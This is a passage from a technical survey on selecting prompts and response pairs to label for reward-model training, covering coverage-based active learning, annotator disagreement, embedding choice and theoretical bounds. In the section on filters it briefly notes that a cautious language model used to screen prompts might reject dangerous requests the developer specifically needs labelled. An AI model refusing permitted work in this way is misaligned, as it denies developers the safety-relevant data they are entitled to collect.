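The two uncertainty rules improved when the hard examples were removed. The diversity rule, which picks examples to make the labelled set indistinguishable from the pool, lost two points. Standard deviations over five runs ranged from 0.9 to 2.6 points, so the loss could be due to chance. But it would also be expected if some of the hard examples helped with unfamiliar data.

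### Are preference labels noisier on odd prompts?

Preferences may also have no right answer for a model to learn. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which three to five people judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed meaningfully on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and classified the causes.

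Underspecified prompts contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. For example, one user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt, both of which are reasonable readings. Another prompt was a sum written in a jumble of words, digits and symbols. One response declined to evaluate it and the other guessed at its meaning. Disputes over this kind of refusal, where the model says it can't do the task, contributed to 4% of disagreements.

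These figures are shares of all disagreements, not the rate at which people disagree about each kind of prompt. People also disagree about clear prompts, and response length mattered in 38% and 44% of cases. Odd prompts plausibly get noisier labels, but the study doesn't measure how much noisier.

The disagreements in MultiPref are a reason not to discard contested prompts automatically. Of these disagreements, 16% involved refusals on safety grounds, and 20% involved a choice between two different refusals. A filter that removed every prompt on which annotators disagree would therefore remove many of the prompts that test how a model handles sensitive requests.

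Hard comparisons may make a model worse as well as use up the labeling budget. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained language models with DPO on half of a preference dataset and measured the loss on each pair in the other half. They repeated this over three random splits and treated pairs with a high average loss as difficult. For four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, training on the easier half of UltraFeedback gave better results than training on all of it.

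Gao and colleagues also reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset. Performance didn't recover, so they conclude that mislabelling isn't the main cause. Their test makes it unlikely that most of those labels were backwards. But the result would be the same if people were evenly split on those pairs, because random labels are still random after they are reversed.

### Covering most of the pool

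Several remedies keep the idea of coverage but stop insisting that every prompt be close to a label.

The robust version of k-center used by Sener and Savarese can leave 0.01% of the unlabelled pool uncovered, or five images out of 50,000. It starts from the radius that farthest-first traversal achieves. The best possible radius is between half that value and the full value, so the algorithm tries radii in that range and checks whether the labelling budget is enough to cover all but the permitted number of images. In the toy pool, allowing one prompt to go uncovered changes the best pair to A and B.

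A developer has to guess the allowance in advance. If 1% of the prompts are scattered garbage, an allowance of 0.01% hardly helps. A larger allowance will leave out whichever prompts are hardest to cover, including those in rare languages. Sener and Savarese reported a small gain in accuracy over the greedy method, but they changed both the solver and the treatment of outliers, so the allowance may account for only part of the gain.

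ProbCover, from Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, fixes the radius $\delta$ and chooses the items that bring as much of the pool as possible within that distance of a label. The justification is a bound for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled item:

$$\text{error rate}\;\le\;(1-\text{coverage})+(1-\text{purity})$$

Coverage is the share of items within a radius $\delta$ of a labelled item. Purity is the share of items whose neighbours within $\delta$ all have the same class as they do. If a nearest-neighbour classifier gets an item wrong, either no labelled item is within $\delta$, or the nearest one is within $\delta$ and has a different class, which makes the item impure. With few labels, covering every item requires such a large $\delta$ that purity drops sharply, so it is better to leave some items uncovered.

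The radius determines how ProbCover treats outliers. In the toy pool, with a radius of 1, it chooses A, which covers 60 prompts, and then B, which covers 39. With a radius of 1.5, the first label covers both groups, so the second goes to C. Yehuda and colleagues set the radius by clustering the images into as many groups as there are classes, treating the groups as labels, and taking the largest radius at which 95% of the images have only same-label neighbors within it. This method is hard to apply to preferences because the two classes are "first response better" and "second response better", and clustering prompts doesn't show which one applies.

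MaxHerding, introduced by Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, replaces the sharp boundary with a gradual one. ProbCover treats an item just inside the radius as fully covered and one just outside it as not covered at all. MaxHerding instead greedily maximizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j\in S}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

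Each of the $n$ items in the pool contributes a number between 0 and 1, depending on its distance from the nearest labelled item in $S$. An isolated prompt can therefore add at most $1/n$ to the total, however far away it is. K-medoids has no such limit, because it averages the distances themselves. In the toy pool, K-medoids would prefer C to B if C were more than about 55 away from A. With C at its actual position, MaxHerding picks A and then B for any width $\sigma$.

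### Results with small budgets

Both methods have done better than k-center when labels are scarce. On CIFAR-10, Yehuda and colleagues found ProbCover more accurate than k-center with a budget of 100 images. When they started from 1,000 random labels and added 1,000 more, only ProbCover significantly improved on random sampling. When they started from 5,000 and added 5,000, k-center beat random sampling and ProbCover was the least effective. They also illustrated the small-budget problem with 600 points in a plane, from which k-center selected five points that were all outliers.

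Bae and colleagues found that ProbCover's accuracy depended heavily on the radius, and that the rule for setting it often failed. ProbCover was best on one of their image datasets but clearly behind MaxHerding on two others. They also tested object detection, in which a model locates and names the objects in a photograph. The table gives the average precision over five runs, where higher is better.

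| Labelled images | Random | k-center | MaxHerding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 600 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 33.4 | 33.2 | 34.9 |

In these rows, MaxHerding leads k-center by 1.2 to 2.2 points and random sampling by 0.8 to 1.5. But all of these experiments used images with settled labels, so they don't show how either method would perform on disputed preferences.

*Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) multiplies each item's contribution by the current model's uncertainty about it, so an odd prompt can still be chosen if the model is uncertain enough about it. With a kernel of width 1, C would overtake B in the toy pool if the model were about 25 times as uncertain about C as about the coding questions. The method also narrows the kernel as labels accumulate, until it behaves like ordinary uncertainty sampling. At that point, neither a useful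 isolated prompt nor a garbage one needs neighbours to be chosen.

### Scaling, filters and caps

The simplest remedy is to scale every vector to length 1, which removes the advantage of long vectors. It also moves C between A and B on the unit circle, so farthest-first traversal from A now picks B. Wang and colleagues found that scaling gave a large improvement when they selected instruction-tuning data by gradients.

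But scaling vectors to the same length can discard useful information. In D-optimal design, the length of a comparison's vector measures how much the two responses differ. If one pair differs a tenth as much as another in the same direction, labeling it gives roughly a hundredth of the information, yet the two look identical after scaling. Scaling also leaves each vector's direction unchanged, so the vector for the only prompt in a particular language may still point away from all the others.

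A density filter removes the most isolated prompts before selection begins. It gets rid of scattered garbage but keeps template text, because the copies have close neighbours. It also keeps unanswerable prompts that resemble ordinary ones. A quality filter works on content instead, for example by asking a language model whether each prompt makes sense. This could keep an intelligible request in a rare language, if the model understands that language. A model trained to be cautious might also reject dangerous requests as unsuitable, even though the developer specifically needs labels on them.

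Capping the number of labels per cluster limits how many are wasted on any one family of bad prompts. With a cap of five, ten thousand copies of a broken template use at most five labels. The cap helps less with isolated bad prompts, which tend to form clusters of one.

### What a density filter throws away

Every density-based remedy assumes that isolated prompts matter less. That is reasonable for standard image datasets, where all classes are equally common and an isolated image is seldom the only example of anything. Bae and colleagues also tested MaxHerding on unbalanced versions of these datasets, with 50 times as many images in the most common class as in the rarest. K-center generally beat random sampling on these versions, though it had not on the balanced ones. ProbCover's accuracy on two of the datasets sometimes fell as it acquired more labels. MaxHerding still performed well,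 so a method doesn't have to select the most distant points to handle rare classes.

A pool of user prompts is probably closer to the unbalanced case. If some of the rare requests are dangerous, it may be worth wasting a few hundred labels to find a type of prompt for which the reward model gives harmful answers high scores.

Many of the supposedly unlearnable questions in *Mind Your Outliers!* asked the model to read a word on a wall or a car. Current models can read text in images, and such questions matter to blind people who use phone apps to find out what is in front of them. A developer who discarded those questions in 2021 because models couldn't learn them would have lost useful data.

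Gao and colleagues saw a similar effect of model size within one family of models. Training on the easiest 64% of pairs in a preference dataset worked best for a model with 3 billion parameters, while the easiest 81% worked best for one with 14 billion. About a sixth of the pairs were thus too hard for the smaller model but useful to the larger one. A filter tuned to the current reward model may therefore remove labels that would help train its successor.

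Other researchers reject the filter. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) finds that difficult pairs slow down ordinary DPO training but argues that they remain informative with a suitable training method. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) goes further and keeps only pairs with a small gap between the rewards of the two responses. This disagreement is about DPO training on pairs that already have labels, so it doesn't settle which prompts a developer should label for a reward model. It does make it harder to assume that difficult data is worthless.

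### Telling nonsense from rare requests

The version of BALD that Karamcheti and colleagues tested kept choosing questions that the models couldn't learn, even though measures of epistemic uncertainty should in principle help by ignoring noise in the labels. This version estimated uncertainty with dropout, so a more accurate estimate might choose better questions.

Tracking how a model learns each example doesn't separate wasted labels from missing cases either. Snijders and colleagues inspected the examples on which their model had the least confidence in the correct label. In two of the datasets, these examples often had wrong labels or no clear answer. In the third, ANLI, they had fewer such faults and seemed to require harder reasoning, for instance about dates or long passages. Confidence was similarly low in both groups, and the researchers could tell them apart only by reading the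 examples.

Repeated labels offer more direct evidence. If five annotators agree about a strange prompt, it is probably a legitimate request that belongs in the training set. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because it could come from garbled text, a matter of taste or a sensitive request. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. These models distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones better than single-number models did, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use such a model to flag prompts that are likely to divide annotators, but would need several labels per pair to train it and candidate responses for every prompt it checks.

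None of these studies mixed known garbage with known rare requests in one prompt pool and measured how well a filter separated them. That experiment would take few resources, and it would show more about the value of k-center for reward models than another test on photographs.

Developers can waste less time on badly chosen prompts by letting annotators skip them. If rejecting garbled text takes ten seconds and a normal comparison takes five minutes, thirty rejections take as long as one label. The selection rule should then treat a rejected prompt as covered, or k-center will keep selecting prompts from the same area. Annotators should also give a reason for skipping, so that a good question in Icelandic isn't rejected just because the annotator can't read it.

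## Prompts, responses and embeddings: what has to be covered

A batch of prompts can cover a huge range of topics and still teach a reward model very little. If a thousand factual questions on widely varied topics each come with two correct one-line answers, annotators have almost no reason to prefer one answer over the other. The model could learn much more from a hundred prompts whose responses differ in accuracy or tone.

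Much of the evidence that seems to support varied prompts comes from studies that selected response pairs. For example, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) trains reward models on the last-layer embeddings of Google's Gemini Nano and uses those reward models to select responses. The table groups the main studies by what was selected.

| What the rule chose | Study | What the labels trained |
|---|---|---|
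| Prompts, judged by their responses | Guo and colleagues | Language model (DPO) |
| Questions with fixed lists of answers | Mukherjee and colleagues | Linear ranking model |
| Prompts and pairs, in separate steps | He and colleagues; Muldrew and colleagues; Oh and colleagues | Language model (DPO) |
| Prompts with ready-made pairs | Melo and colleagues; Gleave and Irving; *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | Reward model |
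| Prompts with ready-made pairs | Lin and colleagues | Language model (DPO) |
| Pairs, from randomly drawn prompts | Shen and colleagues | Reward model |
| Responses, for given prompts | *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* | Reward model |
| One pair for every prompt | Melikidze and colleagues | Reward model and, separately, language model (DPO) |
| Single responses to score | Chen and colleagues | Evaluator, then language model (DPO) |
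| Pairs of robot movements | Bıyık and colleagues | Linear reward |

None of these studies chose prompts before any responses existed and then trained a reward model on the labels. Chen and colleagues come close with their k-center rule, which uses only the prompts, and so do Melo and colleagues with the version of BAL-PM that drops the uncertainty term and keeps only prompt entropy.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

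Song and colleagues got better results from fewer prompts with more responses each, but those sets also contained more ranked pairs, which could explain the improvement. In other runs, 3,000 prompts with four responses each produced a better language model than 24,000 prompts with two each, even though the smaller set had fewer annotated responses and fewer pairs. The smaller set led by 0.2 to 1.5 points of average reward in all six combinations of training method, base model and test data.

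Extra prompts helped most when there were few to begin with. The table shows the average reward of a 1.3-billion-parameter model when Song and colleagues doubled either the number of prompts or the number of responses per prompt. Both options require the same number of annotated responses.

| Starting set | Score at the start | Twice the prompts | Twice the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 prompts, two responses each | 47.6 | 50.1 | 52.3 |
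| 12,000 prompts, two responses each | 52.8 | 53.8 | 55.3 |

Much of the benefit of extra responses may not carry over to reward models. One of the two training methods was ordinary fine-tuning on the top-ranked response, which ignores the rest of the ranking. It still gained 1.3 to 2.4 points when the same number of annotated responses covered half as many prompts, with four responses each instead of two. The best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, so the language model had better examples to copy, but a reward model doesn't learn by copying. Also, the reward model that ranked the responses and the one that scored the results both came from the OpenAssistant project, so responses the first ranked highest would tend to get high scores from the second.

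Song and colleagues also tested prompt diversity at a fixed size. They defined it as

$$d=r_{\text{unique}}\,\sqrt m$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts and $r_{\text{unique}}$ is the number of distinct two-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences. Across datasets of 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, the trained models' scores followed $d$ more closely than they followed $m$. But $d$ varied mainly because the datasets differed in size, so this fit says little about choosing a more varied set of a given size.

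Their other experiment is more useful for that. They started with 6,000 prompts and added 6,000 more, chosen either at random or because their wording overlapped little with that of existing prompts. The second method raised $d$ by 5%. Scores improved in five of six settings and fell in the other, with an average gain of 0.25 points. Doubling the responses had added ten times as much in the larger set above, although it also required twice as many annotations. This is weak evidence for prompt diversity, and overlap in wording is a weak way to test it because two prompts can ask for the same thing in different words.

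### Breadth and label quality in reward-model data

*WildReward* (2026) comes closer to testing diversity on reward models, which it trains on feedback from users' ordinary conversations with chatbots. It compares pairs of equal-sized datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other. At every size tested, the reward model trained on data from more users was better.

This is good evidence for breadth, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. More users bring more topics, but also a wider range of tastes and ways of showing dissatisfaction. A developer who drew equally varied prompts from a few heavy users might not get the same benefit.

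Broad coverage also seems to help only if the labels are reliable. Liu and colleagues collected existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources to train Skywork-Reward-V2. Adding 12 million of these pairs unchecked did not improve on their starting reward model, but performance kept rising with more data when they removed or corrected bad pairs before training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.8% of an early version of the curated mixture, about 290,000 pairs, already outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

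In the same study, a reward model started with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Adding pairs that language models had checked without human guidance raised the score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs that people had checked raised it by 2.3 points.

The score also depended on how the annotators worked. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved it by 0.4 points. They improved it by 1.1 points when they also saw a language model's notes on what a good answer would need, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol and could use search engines and other tools. A developer might therefore gain more by giving annotators better tools than by refining the rule that picks their prompts.

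A prompt's topic is also an unreliable guide to what a model will learn from its label. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes starting with 100,000 DPO prompts drawn almost uniformly at random, except that at most 35% could come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The developers found this to be a strong baseline.

They then tested how preference pairs from each subject affected the results. The difference between the two responses did not always concern the subject of the prompt, so pairs from one subject didn't reliably improve the model in that subject. For example, a coding prompt with two equally correct programs that differ only in their comments may teach a model more about explanation than about code.

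### ActiveUltraFeedback: every prompt and one pair

Melikidze and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of ways to choose responses. They kept all of the roughly 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback and had 30 language models from 12 families answer each one. The procedure for each batch of 64 prompts was:

1. Predict the reward of every response, and the uncertainty of that prediction, with an ensemble of 20 small networks.
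2. Pick two responses to each prompt.
3. Have a large language model score them for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, and prefer the one with the higher average.
4. Retrain the ensemble on the labels so far.

They then used each finished dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, a language model with DPO. The table shows the gains over the starting model, in percentage points. The reward-model column uses Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2, and the DPO column averages four benchmarks.

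| Rule | The two responses it picks | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | 28.7 | 3.6 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, after judging every one | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| DeltaQwen | One from a large Qwen model and one from a small one, assuming the large one is better | 10.0 | 13.7 |
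| InfoMax | The pair with the least certain outcome | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| DTS | The top responses in two random draws of plausible rewards | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | The response most sure to hold up against every rival, and its toughest rival | 23.0 | 1.6 |
| DRTS | The top response in one random draw and the bottom response in another | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 33.9 | 12.0 |

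Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 2 points for reward models and 0.8 points for DPO as noise. By that standard, random pairs did as well for reward models as InfoMax and the UltraFeedback rule, and clearly better than DTS, MaxMinLCB and DeltaQwen. Random pairs achieved 82% of the best rule's gain for reward models but only a third of it for DPO, so DPO results alone would greatly understate how well random pairs work for reward models.

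DeltaQwen had the best result with DPO but by far the worst for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward-model result to a lack of variety, because every comparison is between responses from the same two models. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to recognize the larger model's style, which would help little in judging responses from other models.

They also suggest that reward models need diversity more than they need large differences in quality. Their results only partly support this, because MaxMin, DRTS and DeltaUCB all look for large differences and beat random pairs. DTS, which did worse than random, tends to compare two strong responses. Its preferred and rejected responses had average scores of 4.9 and 4.6 out of 5, against 4.7 and 2.1 for DeltaUCB. Reward models seem to do best with clear differences between responses from many sources.

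Melikidze and colleagues report a large saving in labels for DPO. The saving was only about a third for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the complete dataset without active selection.

DeltaUCB had some advantages over random selection. Its ensemble used the internal representation of a Skywork-Reward-V2 model already trained on millions of curated pairs. Melikidze and colleagues also tried up to 12 settings for each rule that used the ensemble and kept the one with the best score on RewardBench 2, the benchmark in the table. Scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the best of 12 equally good settings would score about 1.8 points above average by luck. This luck could explain some of DeltaUCB's 6.1-point lead over random pairs, but probably not most.

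### The same rules on other prompts

Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other sets of prompts. The table shows the reward model's gain in percentage points, including the gain from training on each set's original responses and labels.

| Prompts | Number of prompts | Random pairs | DeltaUCB | Original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 27.8 | 33.9 | 29.5 |
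| Skywork | 80,000 | 22.3 | 26.2 | 37.7 |
| Both together | 140,000 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 37.8 |
| Tülu 3 | 272,000 | 36.0 | 38.3 | 29.7 |

With random pairs, the choice of prompt set changed the result by up to 13.7 points, more than twice DeltaUCB's largest lead over random pairs. The size of the prompt set can't fully explain this, because adding the 80,000 Skywork prompts to UltraFeedback didn't help with either rule for choosing pairs. These results suggest that choosing prompts well could matter a great deal. But these sets weren't chosen to differ only in diversity, and Melikidze and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work.

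The Skywork row shows how much results can depend on parts of a comparison other than the prompt. All three columns use the same prompts, but the original pairs gave 15.4 points more than random pairs from the 30 models. Skywork's creators curated the original pairs for reward models, and both the responses and the labels differ, so it is unclear which mattered more. A measure of prompt coverage would give all three datasets the same score.

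Variety among responses isn't always useful either. When Melikidze and colleagues limited the DRTS rule to the 15 largest models, its average gain with DPO fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With only the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 9.0 points, so a wide spread in quality mattered more than the number of models.

Getting more variety out of one model is harder. *DCRM* (2025) raised the number of responses per prompt from five to eight, all from the same model, and the trained model's benchmark scores rose by less than a point. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) tried asking a model for different answers and making its sampling more random. Both methods made the responses worse overall, apparently because many of the new answers were bad.

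### What an embedding treats as different

A rule that spreads labels also needs a measure of difference. General-purpose embeddings mostly reflect topic and wording, which may have little to do with what people prefer. Questions about baking bread and changing a tyre are far apart in topic, but people want both answers to give correct steps in a sensible order. Requests for a poem for a grandmother's birthday and for her funeral are almost identical in wording, but a joke that suits the birthday poem could ruin the funeral poem.

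Liu and colleagues partly address this by embedding each prompt together with a language model's notes on it. They do this when they search the pool for comparisons like the ones their reward model got wrong. The notes give the type of task, how objective and how controversial the judgement is, the qualities the user wants, and a guideline for choosing between the responses. Two prompts on unrelated topics can then be close if they call for the same kind of judgement. Retrieving similar human-labelled examples to show the language models that did the labelling improved the reward model by 0.9 points. That gain is for retrieval as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the notes contributed.

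Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, ran the clearest experiment on the choice of embedding, because they kept the measure of diversity fixed and changed only the vectors. They used the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of different directions in a dataset. Scale every vector $g_i$ to length 1 and let $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the average of $g_ig_i^\top$. The score is

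$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j\lambda_j\log\lambda_j\Big)$$

It is 1 if all the vectors are the same, and $k$ if they are divided equally among $k$ perpendicular directions. The toy pool scores 1.96, just below the maximum of 2 for two-dimensional vectors.

Jung and colleagues generated 1.5 million examples for each of two tasks, mathematics and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They built 300 training sets of varying diversity and trained a model on each. They calculated Vendi scores twice, once with a leading general-purpose embedding and once with gradients from a small language model. The table shows the rank correlation between the score and performance on seven unfamiliar benchmarks, for the largest training sets.

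| Vectors | Mathematics | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose embedding | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Gradients | 0.90 | 0.89 |

In a second experiment, the embedding score missed differences in reasoning. Jung and colleagues made one set of mathematics problems from 10,000 example problems and 100 fictional personas, and another from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. The first set had more kinds of reasoning, while the second had more topics and styles of phrasing. A model trained on 10,000 problems from the first set scored 55 on the unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 38 for a model trained on the same number from the second. The gradient score correctly rated the first set as more diverse (63 against 52), but the embedding score was higher for the second (24 against 22).

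So the set that scored higher on the embedding measure produced a much worse model. Something similar could happen with preference labels if a rule selects prompts on many topics that all test the same quality in a response. But these models were learning to solve problems from written solutions, and the correlations don't show how well a selection rule based on gradients would work. *Spokes* (2026) applies such a rule to pretraining data, selecting for diversity in gradients.

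Chen and colleagues' test of k-center is the closest comparison on preference data. In that test, including the responses in the distance made a noticeable difference only at the smallest budget.

### Reward features and gradients

In a neural reward model, as in a linear one, the label on a comparison affects only the length and sign of its gradient. Scaling the gradient to length 1 removes the difference in length, and the sign cancels in $gg^\top$, so a developer can calculate the Vendi score of a batch without any labels. The developer must still generate both responses, so gradients take more computation than prompt embeddings.

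Shen and colleagues used last-layer features for D-optimal design. These features are in effect a form of gradient that takes little compute, but they leave out how a comparison would change the earlier layers. Jung and colleagues used full gradients, compressed to 1,024 dimensions, an eighth as many as in ActiveDPO.

There is some evidence that distance is best measured in a model's deeper layers. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared a language model's internal representations of prompts paired with responses that people had either preferred or rejected. On average, examples with the same verdict had more similar representations than examples with different verdicts, and this gap grew in deeper layers. In the deep layers, examples with similar representations also tended to have similar rewards.

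Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, ran a more practical test of whether labels also apply to nearby points in this space. They started with 1,000 labelled comparisons and took the last-layer vector for each prompt with its response. They compressed these vectors to as few as 16 numbers, added small random changes, expanded the results into new vectors, and gave them the original labels. Reward models trained on the enlarged set did better than those trained with extra responses written and labelled by language models.

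Tao and colleagues prove that the preferred response in a synthetic pair keeps its reward lead, less an amount that grows with the random changes and the compression error. A clear preference therefore survives small changes, but a near-tie may flip. They also used the labels to train the compression to keep preferred and rejected responses apart, so the result doesn't extend to an ordinary embedding, and still less to distances between prompts alone.

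Relying on the reward model's own features has the same weakness here as in D-optimal design, because the features may be poor early in training. If they don't capture whether a citation is real, an answer with an invented reference may have almost the same features as one with a genuine reference, and a rule based on those features gives no basis for selecting the pair. Retraining after each batch can fix this only if such pairs are selected some other way, so a developer could choose some comparisons with a general-purpose embedding or at random.

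### Learning which examples matter

A developer who knows what the reward model is for can try to learn which examples are useful instead of relying on distance. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, did this with 155,577 human comparisons from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and a target set of 6,796 reliable comparisons on science, mathematics and coding. They gave every Arena comparison a weight, trained a reward model with half a billion parameters, and calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on the target set. They then adjusted the weights and repeated these steps.

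On separate comparisons from the same technical subjects, the final reward model had a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that kept or discarded whole examples. Training on all the Arena data with equal weights gave a loss about 15% to 18% higher than training with the learned weights, or roughly 0.68. A model that calls every comparison a tie would score 0.69. This small model therefore learned almost nothing useful about technical answers from a large and varied pool until the weights emphasized the right parts of it.

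This method needs labels for both the pool and the target set, so it makes better use of existing labels but doesn't reduce how many a developer has to buy. Driss and colleagues also trained a version that computes each example's weight from its embedding, so it can score examples that arrive later. If that embedding left out the verdict, a developer could label a small random sample, learn the weights, and use them to decide which comparisons to label next.

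## When coverage pays: budget size, distribution shift and use of the reward model

Whether to spread labels widely depends on which prompts the reward model has to handle accurately. A developer who cares about the average prompt in the pool can need different labels from one who expects unfamiliar prompts later, even if both have the same pool and the same kind of model.

### Average error and worst-case error

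The toy pool has 60 everyday questions at A = (1, 0), 39 coding questions at B = (0, 1) and one odd prompt at C = (4, 4). Treat these vectors as feature differences $z$, and suppose that the reward really is linear and every label has the same noise variance $\sigma^2$. If a developer divides $n$ labels in shares $\pi_i$, the variance of the predicted reward difference at $z$ is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,z^\top V(\pi)^{-1}z,\qquad V(\pi)=\sum_i\pi_i\,z_iz_i^\top$$

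The table shows the factor that multiplies $\sigma^2/n$ for three ways of dividing the labels. Random sampling gives C 1% of the labels, and D-optimal design gives it 49%. The last column uses the division that minimizes the average over the pool, which puts about 52% of the labels on A, 36% on B and 12% on C.

| | Random | D-optimal | Best pool average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions (A) | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.21 |
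| Coding questions (B) | 1.94 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Odd prompt (C) | 40.4 | 2.00 | 7.50 |
| Average over the pool | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Average if all three types are equally common | 14.6 | 2.00 | 3.34 |

Random sampling is more accurate than D-optimal design on 99 of the 100 prompts, but on the remaining prompt it would need about 20 times as many labels to match D-optimal design. If the three prompt types become equally common in use, D-optimal design is far more accurate on average.

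The tie on the pool average is expected. Under random sampling, the average over the pool always equals the number of features, which is 2 here. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, the largest factor under D-optimal design is also 2, so its average can't exceed 2 for any mix of these prompts. The average under random sampling can exceed 2 when the mix differs from the pool's.

The last column beats random sampling on all three types, because each label on C gives so much information about both weights. This result assumes equal noise, which fails under the Bradley-Terry model if the reward difference at C is large.

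The change in the mix made predictions so much worse because C's vector is long, which magnifies every error in the weights. Rarity alone doesn't make C hard to predict. If we scale its vector to length 1, random sampling's factor at C drops from 40.4 to 2.07, and the method's average factor over equally common types is only 2.09.

A wrong model changes the comparison. Suppose the true reward differences are 1 at A, 1 at B and 2 at C. A linear model that fits A and B exactly would predict 8 at C, so it can't fit all three. With unlimited labels, least squares would settle on these predictions:

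| | Truth | Random | D-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| B | 1 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| C | 2 | 5.58 | 2.10 |

D-optimal design now gets the odd prompt nearly right but fits the other 99 worse. Its mean squared error over the pool is 0.54, against 0.21 for random sampling, and more labels wouldn't help. If the three types are equally common, D-optimal design still has the lower error, at 0.37 against 4.33. Reweighting the labels to match the prompts in use would remove the bias from the selection. A neural reward model could also fit all three points, but it would need labels at each.

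### Covering the prompts and responses in use

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extend this reasoning from the toy pool to any linear reward under the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $zz^\top$ over the $n$ labelled comparisons, and let $\hat\eta$ be the estimate of the true weights $\eta$. With high probability, and leaving out constants and the confidence level,

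$$\sqrt{(\hat\eta-\eta)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\eta-\eta)}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ gives little weight to errors in directions that the labels hardly cover, so this bound can be small while those errors are large. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the predicted reward difference for a new comparison $z$ is at most the left-hand side times $\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$. This multiplier, the square root of the factor in the first table, is large for any comparison that depends on poorly covered directions.

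These gaps matter more once a developer optimizes against the reward model. Zhu and colleagues prove that in some cases, always choosing the response with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many labels the developer collects. A response that rarely appears in the data can look best because it won a label by chance, and labels on other responses don't correct the mistake. A pessimistic method, which marks down responses with little data, avoids this. Its loss shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided the data cover what a good policy would do.

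Theorists express this condition with a concentrability coefficient. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the version

$$C^\star=\sum_x\nu_0(x)\sum_y\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\nu_0$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi^\star$ is the policy the developer hopes to match and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the source of the labelled responses. If $\pi^\star$ always gives a response that makes up 5% of the labelled responses to each prompt, the coefficient is 20. If that response never appears in the data, the coefficient is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that consistent improvement from the data alone is then impossible. Nobody can calculate the coefficient exactly, because it depends on the unknown best policy.

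This formula uses one prompt distribution throughout, so it measures coverage of responses only. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, allow the prompts to change as well. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and compare a policy's average learned reward with its average true reward. The gap is at most

$$C_{\text{prompt}}\times C_{\text{policy}}\times\sqrt{L}$$

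where $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution that supplied the labels. If $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts in use and $\rho_{\text{label}}$ the distribution of labelled prompts, then

$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\sqrt{\sum_x\frac{\rho(x)^2}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}}$$

$C_{\text{policy}}$ makes the same comparison between the trained policy's responses and the labelled ones, using the prompt where they differ most. Both coefficients equal 1 if nothing changes. For the toy pool, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is:

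| Prompts in use | Random labels | D-optimal labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the pool | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Three types equally common | 3.40 | 1.05 |

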